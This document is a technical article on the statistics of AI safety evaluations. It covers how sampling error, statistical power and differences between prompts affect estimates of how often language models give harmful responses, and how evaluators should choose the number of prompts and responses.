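# Statistical power and variance in evaluations of AI safety training across heterogeneous prompts

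## Harmful-output rates, sampling error and statistical power

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model gives harmful responses. Developers run it before and after safety training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests or answer them harmlessly, and take the difference between the two results as the effect of the training. The statistical power of this comparison is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size. Power rises with the number of prompts. It is low when harmful responses are rare and the improvement is modest, which is common for models that have already had some safety training.

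### The parts of a safety evaluation

According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before releasing a model. The laboratory assembles adversarial prompts, scores the model's responses for harmfulness and compares the results with those of earlier versions or with a fixed limit. Regulators have begun to base oversight decisions on these results.

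Some of the prompts are plain requests for something harmful. Others are jailbreaks, which wrap such a request in text designed to get past the model's refusals. Evaluators often pick hard cases. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, includes a benchmark built around conversations that OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so a rate of 2% on a test like this does not mean that 2% of users' conversations go wrong.

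A language model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and comply on the next, because it draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution that it recomputes at every step. Evaluators can set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero so that the model always takes the most likely token, but some variation remains. One cause is the way a provider batches requests together, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but this point applies to both. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the test environment and the scoring procedure as sources of variation, and objects that evaluators often treat a model as a deterministic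 function anyway.

Each prompt has a per-prompt rate, the probability that a response to it is harmful. The model's harmful-output rate is the average of these rates over prompts. A model can have a harmful-output rate of 2.0% because it occasionally gives harmful responses to many prompts or because it nearly always gives them to a few.

A judge then labels each response harmful or not. The judge may be a person or a fixed rule, but it is often a second language model applying written criteria. Evaluators are supposed to check that model's labels against human ones on a sample. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher harm rate from the same responses. Kaur concludes that a harm rate is not a property of the model, since it also depends on the scoring rule, the sampling settings, how the prompts try to draw out harm and the kind of threat the evaluators have in mind.

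A before-and-after comparison has to hold all of that fixed. OpenAI cautions in its system card that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

Developers often report the share of safe responses instead of harmful ones, which can give quite a different impression of the same results. OpenAI reports that the success rate in resisting indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

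### Three questions about one result

Suppose that safety training lowers a model's harmful-output rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. The safety gain is the fall in the rate, here half a percentage point. It removes a quarter of the harmful responses, or 5,000 per million prompts of this kind. A developer may have any of three questions about these two figures, and the margin of error is different for each.

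The developer may reasonably care only about these exact prompts, for instance when re-running the jailbreaks that broke an earlier model to check that they no longer work. The prompts are then fixed, so the only randomness comes from the model's responses and the judge's labels. Sampling more responses to each prompt shrinks the error from the responses towards zero. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on a fixed set of prompts "benchmark accuracy". They write about right and wrong answers, but the idea applies directly to harmful and harmless ones.

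More often, developers use the prompts to estimate a model's performance on all similar requests, which Keller and colleagues call its generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen super-population of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plainer account of the same work, uses the terms "question universe" and "luck of the draw". A different set of prompts from that universe would have given a somewhat different rate, even if the evaluators had sampled enough responses to know every per-prompt rate exactly. Reducing this error requires more prompts, because extra responses to the same prompts cannot remove it.

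The assumption that prompts are drawn at random is hard to justify in safety work, because no list of all harmful requests exists to draw from. Instead, people write the prompts, collect them from users, or generate them with another model. The usual margin of error accounts for chance variation in sampling from the intended population, but not for the error that arises when the prompts resemble a different one. Kaur therefore treats matching the test prompts to real use as a separate requirement from having enough of them.

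A laboratory that has finished one training run (one execution of the procedure, which yields one model) may also want to know whether the same method would work again on its next model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, the particular model that was tested, from the procedure that made it. Training is partly random, for example in the order in which the model sees its examples, so repeating the procedure gives a slightly different model. A single trained model is therefore a sample of one for judging the procedure, however many prompts the evaluators use. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) finds the two conflated in jailbreak benchmarks, where the result from one saved model is treated as a fact about its data and training.

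An error bar that is right for one of these purposes can be wrong for another. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces the work on benchmark and generalized accuracy and gives an example. The most common way to calculate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. An interval based on this standard error is valid for the wider population of questions but unnecessarily wide for the fixed benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence for a difference in the population is inconclusive.

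### Twenty failures against fifteen

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repetitions of the evaluation, or roughly how far a result typically lands from the true value. When a model gives one response to each of *n* independently drawn prompts and a share *p* of the responses is harmful, the standard error of that share is

√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

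If the developer in the example uses 1,000 prompts per model, the untrained model should produce about 20 harmful responses at a rate of 2.0%, and the trained model about 15 at 1.5%. The formula gives standard errors of 0.44 and 0.38 percentage points, or 4.4 and 3.8 harmful responses. Counts of 16 or 24 before training, or 11 or 19 after it, would therefore not be unusual.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If evaluators compute many such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them will contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes this long series of intervals, not any single one. If the counts are exactly 20 and 15, the interval runs from 1.1% to 2.9% before training and from about 0.7% to 2.3% after it.

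The developer wants an interval for the gain, which is the difference between the two rates. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors. That comes to 0.59 percentage points, more than the half-point gain. The 95% interval for the change in the harmful-output rate therefore runs from a fall of 1.65 points to a rise of 0.65. This calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt can narrow the interval.

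If training has no effect and both models have a true failure rate of 1.75%, their failure counts on 1,000 prompts each will differ by five or more, in either direction, about 44% of the time. Sampling error can also hide a real improvement. If training lowers the true rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trained model will still show at least as many failures as the untrained one in about 22% of evaluations of this size. A developer who compared only the raw counts would then see no benefit from training that removes a quarter of harmful outputs.

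### Significance and power

A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, which here is that safety training left the harmful-output rate unchanged. The P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. For 20 failures against 15, it is about 0.39. Evaluators call a result statistically significant when the P value is at or below a significance threshold, or alpha, which is usually 5%. Greenland and colleagues insist on distinguishing alpha, which evaluators should fix in advance as part of the design, from the P value, which is unknown until the data are in. The test in the running example is two-sided, so it counts a large gap in either direction, because safety training can make a model worse and a developer would want to know if it did.

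Such a test can show a gain that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). The significance threshold, alpha, limits false positives. With a two-sided alpha of 5%, about one in twenty comparisons between equally safe models will show a significant difference, and half of those will look like gains. Power is the probability of detecting a real gain of a stated size. At the customary target of 80%, the test will miss one in five real gains of that size.

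With 1,000 prompts per model, the power to detect the fall from 2.0% to 1.5% is about 14%. If the untrained model fails 20 times, the trained one must fail no more than 9 times for the difference to reach significance by the ordinary test. Even 10 failures, half as many, would fall just short. The few evaluations that do reach significance will therefore usually show a fall of about one percentage point or more, and a developer who publishes such a result in good faith will report roughly twice the true gain or more.

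A non-significant result is not evidence that nothing changed. Greenland and colleagues list that reading among the common errors, because data that would be unsurprising with no effect would often be just as unsurprising with a sizeable one. This applies to declines as well as improvements. In its tests with image inputs, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a decline in the hate category that the company describes as "not statistically significant". That description offers little reassurance if the test could have detected only a very large decline.

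The minimum detectable gain is the smallest safety gain that a design will detect with the stated power, and evaluators can calculate it before they sample any responses. For 1,000 prompts per model, a starting rate of 2.0%, a two-sided threshold of 5% and 80% power, it is roughly 1.4 percentage points, so the training would have to lower the rate to about 0.6%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators use such a calculation, where possible, to choose the number of test items, and that they weigh the result against cost. Detecting the half-point gain with 80% power would take more than 10,000 prompts per model.

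## How harmful-output rates differ from prompt to prompt

A harmful-output rate of 2.0% is an average over prompts that may have little in common. Heterogeneity means that the rate differs from prompt to prompt, and the distribution of per-prompt rates describes these differences. Two sets of prompts with the same average can have very different distributions. In the set whose rates vary more, an evaluator learns less about the average from repeating a prompt, and the result depends more on which prompts are in the test.

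### Three populations with the same average

Suppose an evaluator picks a prompt at random, samples one response and scores it 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Let *p* be the per-prompt rate of that prompt and *m* the average of *p* over all prompts. The variance of the score is *m*(1 − *m*), and it has two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Var(*p*) is the variance of the per-prompt rates, so it comes from differences between prompts. The other part is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over prompts, and it comes from the randomness of the responses to any one prompt. The intra-prompt correlation, ρ, is the share that comes from differences between prompts:

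ρ = Var(*p*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

The intraclass correlation ρ is zero when all prompts have the same harmful-output rate, and one when every prompt draws a harmful response either always or never. It is named for the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, which it equals. If the first response is harmful, the second is harmful with probability *m* + ρ(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean rate across prompts.

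A 2% average is compatible with any value of ρ. At one extreme, every prompt has a rate of exactly 2%. At the other, one prompt in fifty always draws a harmful response and the rest never do. Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe the cases in between. With parameters 0.02 and 0.98, for example, 87% of prompts have a rate below 0.1%, while the 1.4% of prompts that draw harmful responses more than half the time account for about half of all harmful responses.

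| Population with a 2% average | ρ | Chance that a second response is harmful if the first was | Prompts with a harmful response in 10 tries | Prompts with a harmful response in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 2% | 0 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Beta(0.02, 0.98) | 0.5 | 51% | 6% | 10% |
| One prompt in fifty always harmful | 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% |

An evaluator who samples one response per prompt cannot tell these populations apart, because each gives about 20 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts. The evaluator can distinguish them by sampling each prompt several times.

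### Evidence from repeated responses

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and a judge classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of prompts received responses in more than one category.

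That is a lot of instability, but far less than there would be if every prompt had the same chance of a refusal. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a different judge classified 83.1% of responses as refusals, and 32% of prompts changed category. That share would have been zero if each prompt had a fixed outcome, and more than 97% if every prompt had an 83.1% chance of a refusal on each of 20 independent responses.

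Larsen's percentages count a switch from a refusal to a hedged partial answer as a change, so they do not measure how often a model switches between safe and harmful responses. The 20 responses also mix several temperatures. At temperature zero, 9.5% of prompts changed category, compared with 19.6% at temperature 1.0. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

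The variation that remains at temperature zero can reverse a comparison. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes running the same four saved models twice on 200 prompts, with one response per prompt at temperature zero. In one run, a model trained with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO gave 20 unsafe responses and the baseline gave 14. In the other run, the baseline gave more. The main analysis instead used eight responses per prompt.

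*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 90 prompts at temperature zero from four models, including GPT-4o. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower than in a conventional test with three responses per prompt, so some prompts must therefore cause failures only some of the time. The measured failure rates depend heavily on the definition of failure. Besides harmful responses, Broadwater counts gibberish and any answer to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal. By that definition Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time, but only 5.4% of its responses were actually harmful.

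Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. This is true of averages over many prompts, but for a single prompt with a true rate of 2%, 50 responses still leave a standard error of two percentage points, as large as the rate itself.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, sampled one response per prompt from each model, and found that 3.66% of the responses were harmful. At least one model gave a harmful response on 509 prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model and 18 drew one from all seven. If the same number of harmful responses had been spread at random across all the prompts, nearly 1,400 prompts would have drawn at least one, and almost certainly none would have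 drawn seven.

Part of this concentration is unsurprising, because only 53% of the prompts were malicious and the rest were ordinary requests. But the malicious prompts must also differ among themselves. If the harmful responses had been spread evenly across them, about 1,250 would have drawn at least one. The models also differ in which prompts they answer harmfully. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful responses and no other model did. Because Mishra and colleagues had only one response per model to each prompt, they cannot distinguish a prompt that one model always answers harmfully from one that all seven occasionally answer harmfully.

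### The Beta-binomial model

To plan a test, an evaluator needs to reduce such patterns to a few numbers. The Beta-binomial model does this in two steps. Each prompt first receives a per-prompt rate at random from a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The model under test then gives *K* independent responses to the prompt, each harmful with that probability. The probability of exactly *k* harmful responses is

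C(*K*, *k*) · B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *K* − *k*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where C(*K*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses out of *K*, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the intra-prompt correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). A large sum *a* + *b* therefore means that the prompts cluster around the average, and a small sum means that they pile up near 0 and 1.

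The model also estimates the harmful-response rate of an individual prompt. After *k* harmful responses out of *K*, the expected rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *K*). Under Beta(0.02, 0.98), a prompt tried five times has an expected rate of 0.3% if no responses were harmful, 17% if one was, and 84% if all five were.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted the model to jailbreak attacks on 159 harmful requests. They often found *a* below 1 and *b* below 2, which puts the intra-prompt correlation above 0.25. The attacks often succeeded, and each attempt could use a newly written attack on the same request. The figures therefore describe differences between requests under attack and may not apply to fixed prompts with an average harmful-output rate of 2%.

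Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a simpler rule for tests with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics and coding benchmarks. When a model's average accuracy is *m*, its accuracies on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(*m*, 1 − *m*) distribution. The two parameters add up to one, so the intra-prompt correlation is 0.5 whatever the average. This means half of the variance in a single score comes from differences between questions and half from the randomness of the model's answers.

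Wang reached this by grouping models of similar accuracy, pooling their answers to each question and comparing the resulting distributions with Beta curves. The curves fitted well, but *a* + *b* tended to fall as accuracy rose, meaning that the questions divided more sharply into ones the models solve and ones they don't. Pooling can also hide part of this division. If one model always solves only the first half of the questions and another always solves only the second half, their pooled accuracy is 50% on every question. The correlation for a single accurate model may therefore be higher than 0.5.

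The rule also fits poorly on multiple-choice tests when a model is close to guessing, because every question then has about the same chance of a right answer. Temperature changes the balance between the two sources of variance. In comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the randomness of the answers contributed more variance than the choice of questions at temperature 0.8, but less at 0.2. An intra-prompt correlation therefore depends on the model, the prompts and the sampling settings.

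All of Wang's data concern correctness, and Wang leaves open how well the findings apply to other kinds of test. Using Beta(0.02, 0.98) for a model with a 2% harmful-output rate is therefore an assumption.

### Checking the rule against safety data

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide data that can test it. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained open-weight models. For each request, they sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 and one greedy response at temperature 0. If the greedy rate stands in for the average *m*, Beta(*m*, 1 − *m*) predicts how many requests will draw at least one harmful response in 10,000. The last column shows this prediction, calculated with the formula above.

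| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000, observed | The same, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 15% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 3% |

The rule's prediction is too low for every model. Random sampling at temperature 1 may produce more harmful responses than greedy sampling, which would explain part of the gap. But the rule would predict 74% for Llama 3.1 8B only if the model's average were nearly 14%.

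The Beta model's main problem is its shape near zero. Beta(*m*, 1 − *m*) gives most requests rates so low that even 10,000 responses would almost never include a harmful one, but many requests actually had low rates that were still high enough to detect. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the model with a share of requests that never draw a harmful response, which would make the fit worse for Llama 3.1 8B.

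The intra-prompt correlation could still be close to 0.5, because very different correlations are consistent with the 74%. A Beta distribution with a mean of 1.6% matches that figure if its correlation is about 0.07. A population in which 1.6% of requests always draw harmful responses and the rest do so about once in 7,500 tries also matches it, with a correlation close to 1. Rates of one in several thousand matter greatly to a company with millions of users, but they add almost nothing to the variance of a single score.

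Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest a correlation above 0.5. If refusal rates followed a Beta distribution with a mean of 83.1% and a correlation of 0.5, about 45% of prompts would give a mixture of refusals and other answers in 20 independent responses. Larsen found changes on only 32% of prompts, even counting switches between partial answers and full compliance. A Beta distribution needs a correlation of roughly 0.65 to match this. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because responses at low temperatures are often near-copies of each other, which leaves less room for change. It also describes failures to refuse, which are more common than harmful responses.

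A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable first guess for planning a safety test, but these data are consistent with a wide range of values and come mostly from small open-weight models. It is safer to plan for several values and then estimate the correlation from a small pilot run on the developer's own model and prompts.

### Estimating the spread from a few responses

The obvious way to estimate the spread is to sample *K* responses to each prompt, calculate the proportion that is harmful, and take the variance of these proportions across prompts. This overstates the differences between prompts, because the proportions also vary by chance. If p̂ is the proportion for one prompt, then

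Var(p̂) = Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *K*

With one response per prompt, each prompt's observed proportion of harmful responses is either 0 or 1, so the prompts appear to differ as much as possible. The apparent intra-prompt correlation is 1, whatever the true value.

Sampling five responses per prompt is better than sampling fewer, but the results are still misleading. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts that all have a true harmful-output rate of 2%. About 904 of them will have no harmful response, 92 will have one and 4 will have two. The evaluator might conclude that most prompts are safe, that 92 have a rate of 20% and that 4 have a rate of 40%. The variance of these proportions is 0.00392, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 between responses to the same prompt, even though all the prompts have the same true rate.

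The remedy is to estimate the chance variation and subtract it. Wang gives a formula that, for harmful-or-not scores, amounts to

Var(*p*) ≈ Var(p̂) − mean of p̂(1 − p̂) / (*K* − 1)

For the identical prompts, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.01568. Dividing it by 4 gives 0.00392, which equals the variance of the proportions, so the corrected estimate is zero. In real data the estimate will rarely be exactly zero. It can be slightly negative when the prompts hardly differ, and the evaluator should read that as a value close to zero.

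If the harmful-response rates of the 1,000 prompts instead follow Beta(0.02, 0.98), the evaluator should expect about 955 prompts with no harmful response in five, 19 with one, 10 with two, 7 with three, 5 with four and 4 with five. The total is again 100 harmful responses out of 5,000, or 2%. The variance of the raw proportions is 0.01168, which gives an apparent correlation of 0.60. The correction subtracts 0.00198 from the variance and lowers the correlation to 0.49, close to the true 0.5.

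Testing more prompts does not remove the bias, because each added prompt brings the same chance variation. Wang measured the bias in estimates of the variance of the difference between two models, using a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. The correction requires at least two sampled responses per prompt.

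Another method is to fit the Beta-binomial model directly to the counts of harmful responses. Feng and colleagues prefer this to fitting a Beta curve to the raw proportions, because the model allows for chance variation in the counts and can handle different numbers of responses per prompt. They used 100 attempts per request to predict what share of requests an attacker would break within 1,000 attempts. Predictions from the raw proportions missed by 12.0 percentage points on average, while the best version of the Beta-binomial method missed by 1.7 points. The raw-proportion predictions were nearly always too low. That method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, because its raw proportion is zero.

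Both methods remove the bias but leave considerable uncertainty when harmful responses are rare. In the example with 1,000 prompts, only 45 drew any harmful response, and removing the four that drew one every time would lower the estimated correlation from 0.49 to 0.37.

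## What differences between prompts do to the variance of an average

Differences between prompts can increase the variance of an average harmful-output rate, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how many responses the evaluator samples per prompt, and on whether the evaluator would repeat the evaluation with new prompts or the same ones.

### The law of total variance

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* prompts independently, samples *K* responses to each, and averages the *n* proportions of harmful responses. Each proportion has the variance given earlier, Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*K*. This follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a random quantity into the variance of its conditional mean and the mean of its conditional variance. The condition here is the choice of prompt. Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the variance by *n*:

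Var(average) = { Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *K* } / *n*

Miller derives this for test scores in general and points out that Var(*p*) is a property of the population of questions, so the evaluator cannot change it. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second.

The formula is easier to use with the intra-prompt correlation ρ. Since Var(*p*) equals ρ*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average rate, the other term is (1 − ρ)*m*(1 − *m*)/*K*, and the two combine into

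Var(average) = [ *m*(1 − *m*) / (*nK*) ] × [ 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ ]

The first bracket is the variance the average would have if all *nK* responses were independent. The second is the design effect, the factor by which correlation between responses to the same prompt multiplies that variance.

### New prompts, repeated responses and reruns

With one response per prompt, the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. A single response to a newly drawn prompt is harmful with probability *m*, whether every prompt has that rate or a few prompts produce all the harmful responses. Its variance is therefore *m*(1 − *m*), and the usual standard error for a proportion is correct even when prompts differ greatly.

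When each prompt gets several responses, differences between prompts increase the variance of the average. If the first response to a prompt is harmful, the second probably is too, so it adds less information than a response to a new prompt would.

Heterogeneity has the opposite effect when the evaluator reruns a fixed set of prompts. The choice of prompts no longer varies, so the first term is zero. With one response per prompt, the variance is E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n* on average, which is smaller than *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* by Var(*p*)/*n*. If 20 of 1,000 prompts always draw a harmful response and the others never do, every rerun gives exactly 20 harmful responses.

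The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for a harmful-output rate of 2% and 1,000 responses.

| Intra-prompt correlation | 1,000 new prompts, one response each | 100 new prompts, ten responses each | The same 1,000 prompts again, one response each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.40 | 0 |

The last column measures how far a run's rate typically falls from the average rate for those particular 1,000 prompts. An evaluator who reruns a test a few times and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error will therefore understate the uncertainty about other prompts. Wang finds this mistake in the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 questions.

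Wang also gives a hypothetical example of how reruns can mislead. Two models can answer only the test questions that leaked into their training data, and each of 100 questions leaks to each model with probability one half. By chance, slightly more questions leak to one model. That model will score higher on every rerun, although neither model is better on new questions. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if some of the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the safety training data.

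Reruns are still the right check when the developer cares only about those prompts, but the spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate of the noise. Wang compares it with calculating the variance of the responses to each question and then averaging those variances. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, both methods estimated the same quantity, but the estimates from total scores had about 500 times the variance.

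### More prompts or more responses

If the total number of responses is fixed and new prompts are freely available, the best design uses one response per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches this result for a different statistic whose variance has the same two terms. At a fixed total, the term for differences between prompts grows in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, while the term for variation among responses to the same prompt does not change.

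In the running example with a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 responses to 100 prompts, ten to each, are about as informative as 182 responses to 182 different prompts. The first ten responses per prompt provide most of the benefit of repetition. For 100 prompts, the standard error is 1.40 points with one response each, 1.04 with ten, and 0.99 with infinitely many.

The evaluator must also avoid treating the 1,000 responses to 100 prompts as independent, which would give a standard error of 0.44 points instead of 1.04. If the average is roughly normally distributed, a nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. To avoid this, Miller calculates one mean per prompt and bases the standard error on the spread of these means. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* instead uses a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly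 drawing prompts from the test set with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's responses together.

A third approach is to divide the number of responses by the design effect, which gives an effective sample size. Kaur warns against using this figure in an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a Beta-binomial interval when the correlation matters.

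Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared two ways of spending a budget of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One design asked each question three times with the same wording. The other used a small pilot to decide whether the next call should go to a new question, a new wording of the instructions or a repetition. It spent its calls on new questions until they ran out and then on new wordings. The design with three repetitions had between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much error as the pilot-based design at every budget. Messing measured correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and the best balance between questions, wordings and repetitions could be different for harmful responses.

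### When repeated responses are worth buying

Prompts are not always free. An expert may have to write each one, or a company may have only a few hundred real incidents to build a test from. If a prompt costs *c* times as much as one response with its judging, the number of responses per prompt that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

*K* = √[ *c* (1 − ρ) / ρ ]

If a prompt costs as much as 25 responses and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the best number of responses per prompt is five. A budget equal to the cost of 30,000 responses would buy 1,000 prompts with five responses each, giving a standard error of 0.34 percentage points at a 2% rate. With one response per prompt, the same budget would buy about 1,150 prompts and give a standard error of 0.41 points. The best number rises to 15 if the correlation is 0.1 and falls to one or two if it is 0.9.

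Two tests with the same average score can therefore call for different designs. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. Collecting repeated answers to each question would therefore reduce the error more on the logic set.

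When only a fixed set of prompts matters, repeated responses are the only way to reduce the sampling error. In the two single-response runs at temperature zero described earlier, the GRPO-trained model was safer in one and the baseline was safer in the other, both by a large margin. The difference almost disappeared with eight responses per prompt at temperature 0.6. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports 244 unsafe responses out of 1,600 for the GRPO-trained model and 247 for the baseline.

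An evaluator may also want the rate for each prompt, for example to find prompts that an attacker could break by trying repeatedly. Suppose the evaluator samples 100 responses to each of 90 prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, those 9,000 responses would estimate an average over similar prompts only about as precisely as 180 responses to different prompts. But one response to each of 180 prompts would reveal almost nothing about which prompts fail occasionally.

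### Larsen's three responses per prompt

Larsen recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt, which seems to contradict the rule of one response per prompt. The recommendation comes from a test of how often a small sample gives a prompt the right label. Larsen treated the most common classification among a prompt's 20 responses as its true label, then compared that label with the majority labels of smaller samples. A single response matched the true label 92.4% of the time, three responses 95.0% and ten responses 97.8%.

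Larsen counts how often a response disagrees with its prompt's usual label. This helps an evaluator sort prompts into ones the model refuses and ones it answers, but it has little bearing on the precision of an average. A prompt that draws a harmful response 30% of the time should contribute 0.3 to the average. A single response contributes either 0 or 1, but over many such prompts the contributions average 0.3. Larsen would count every harmful response to such a prompt as a disagreement, although the average needs to include these responses.

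Suppose an evaluator can collect 876 responses, one for each prompt in Larsen's test. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, sampling three responses to each of 292 prompts instead would double the variance and raise the standard error by 41%. If the evaluator can collect three times as many responses, sampling three per prompt on all 876 prompts lowers the standard error by 18%, whereas tripling the number of prompts, with one response to each, lowers it by 42%.

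Replacing the responses with majority labels would also bias the average. If every prompt had a harmful-output rate of 2%, the majority of three responses would be harmful on only about 0.1% of prompts. Under the Beta(0.02, 0.98) distribution, it would be harmful on 1.7% of prompts, much closer to the true 2%, because most harmful responses would come from prompts that often produce them. An evaluator who samples three responses should therefore average them.

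Three responses are too few even for labelling when rare failures matter. A prompt that elicits harmful output 2% of the time will produce no harmful response in three tries 94% of the time.

### Wang's measurements of the two sources of noise

Wang measured how much of the noise in the difference between two models' scores comes from randomness in their answers (prediction noise) and how much from the choice of questions (data noise). Both models answer the same questions, so difficulty that they share largely cancels out of the difference. The measurements cover many models on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills.

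For such comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models with about 50% accuracy was 4 percentage points with one answer per question. Averaging over many answers reduced it to between 1 and 2 points.

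The contrast was greatest for two models trained from the same starting point, which Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as the randomness of the answers. Averaging 36 answers per question would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per question.

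Repeating questions therefore loses less precision when comparing two models than when measuring one. Compared with asking each question once, using a tenth as many questions with ten answers each multiplies the standard error of a single model's average by 2.3 when the correlation is 0.5. With the ratio that Wang found on SWE-bench Verified, it would raise the standard error of the difference between two models by only slightly more than 10%. One answer per question would still be slightly better if new questions were readily available, but an evaluator who had run out of questions would gain a lot by sampling more answers.

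A comparison before and after safety training also involves two closely related models, so repeated responses may help more than the calculation for a single model implies. However, Wang's evidence comes entirely from tests of correctness. Safety training aims to change responses to harmful prompts, and if it eliminates harmful responses on some prompts but has no effect on others, the difference between the models will vary a great deal from prompt to prompt. A pilot with at least two responses per prompt from each model can measure this variation.

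### Why a lower temperature does not solve the problem

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise between responses, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. A lower temperature makes responses more alike, but it also changes what the test measures and can turn noise that repeated sampling would average out into noise that no number of responses will remove.

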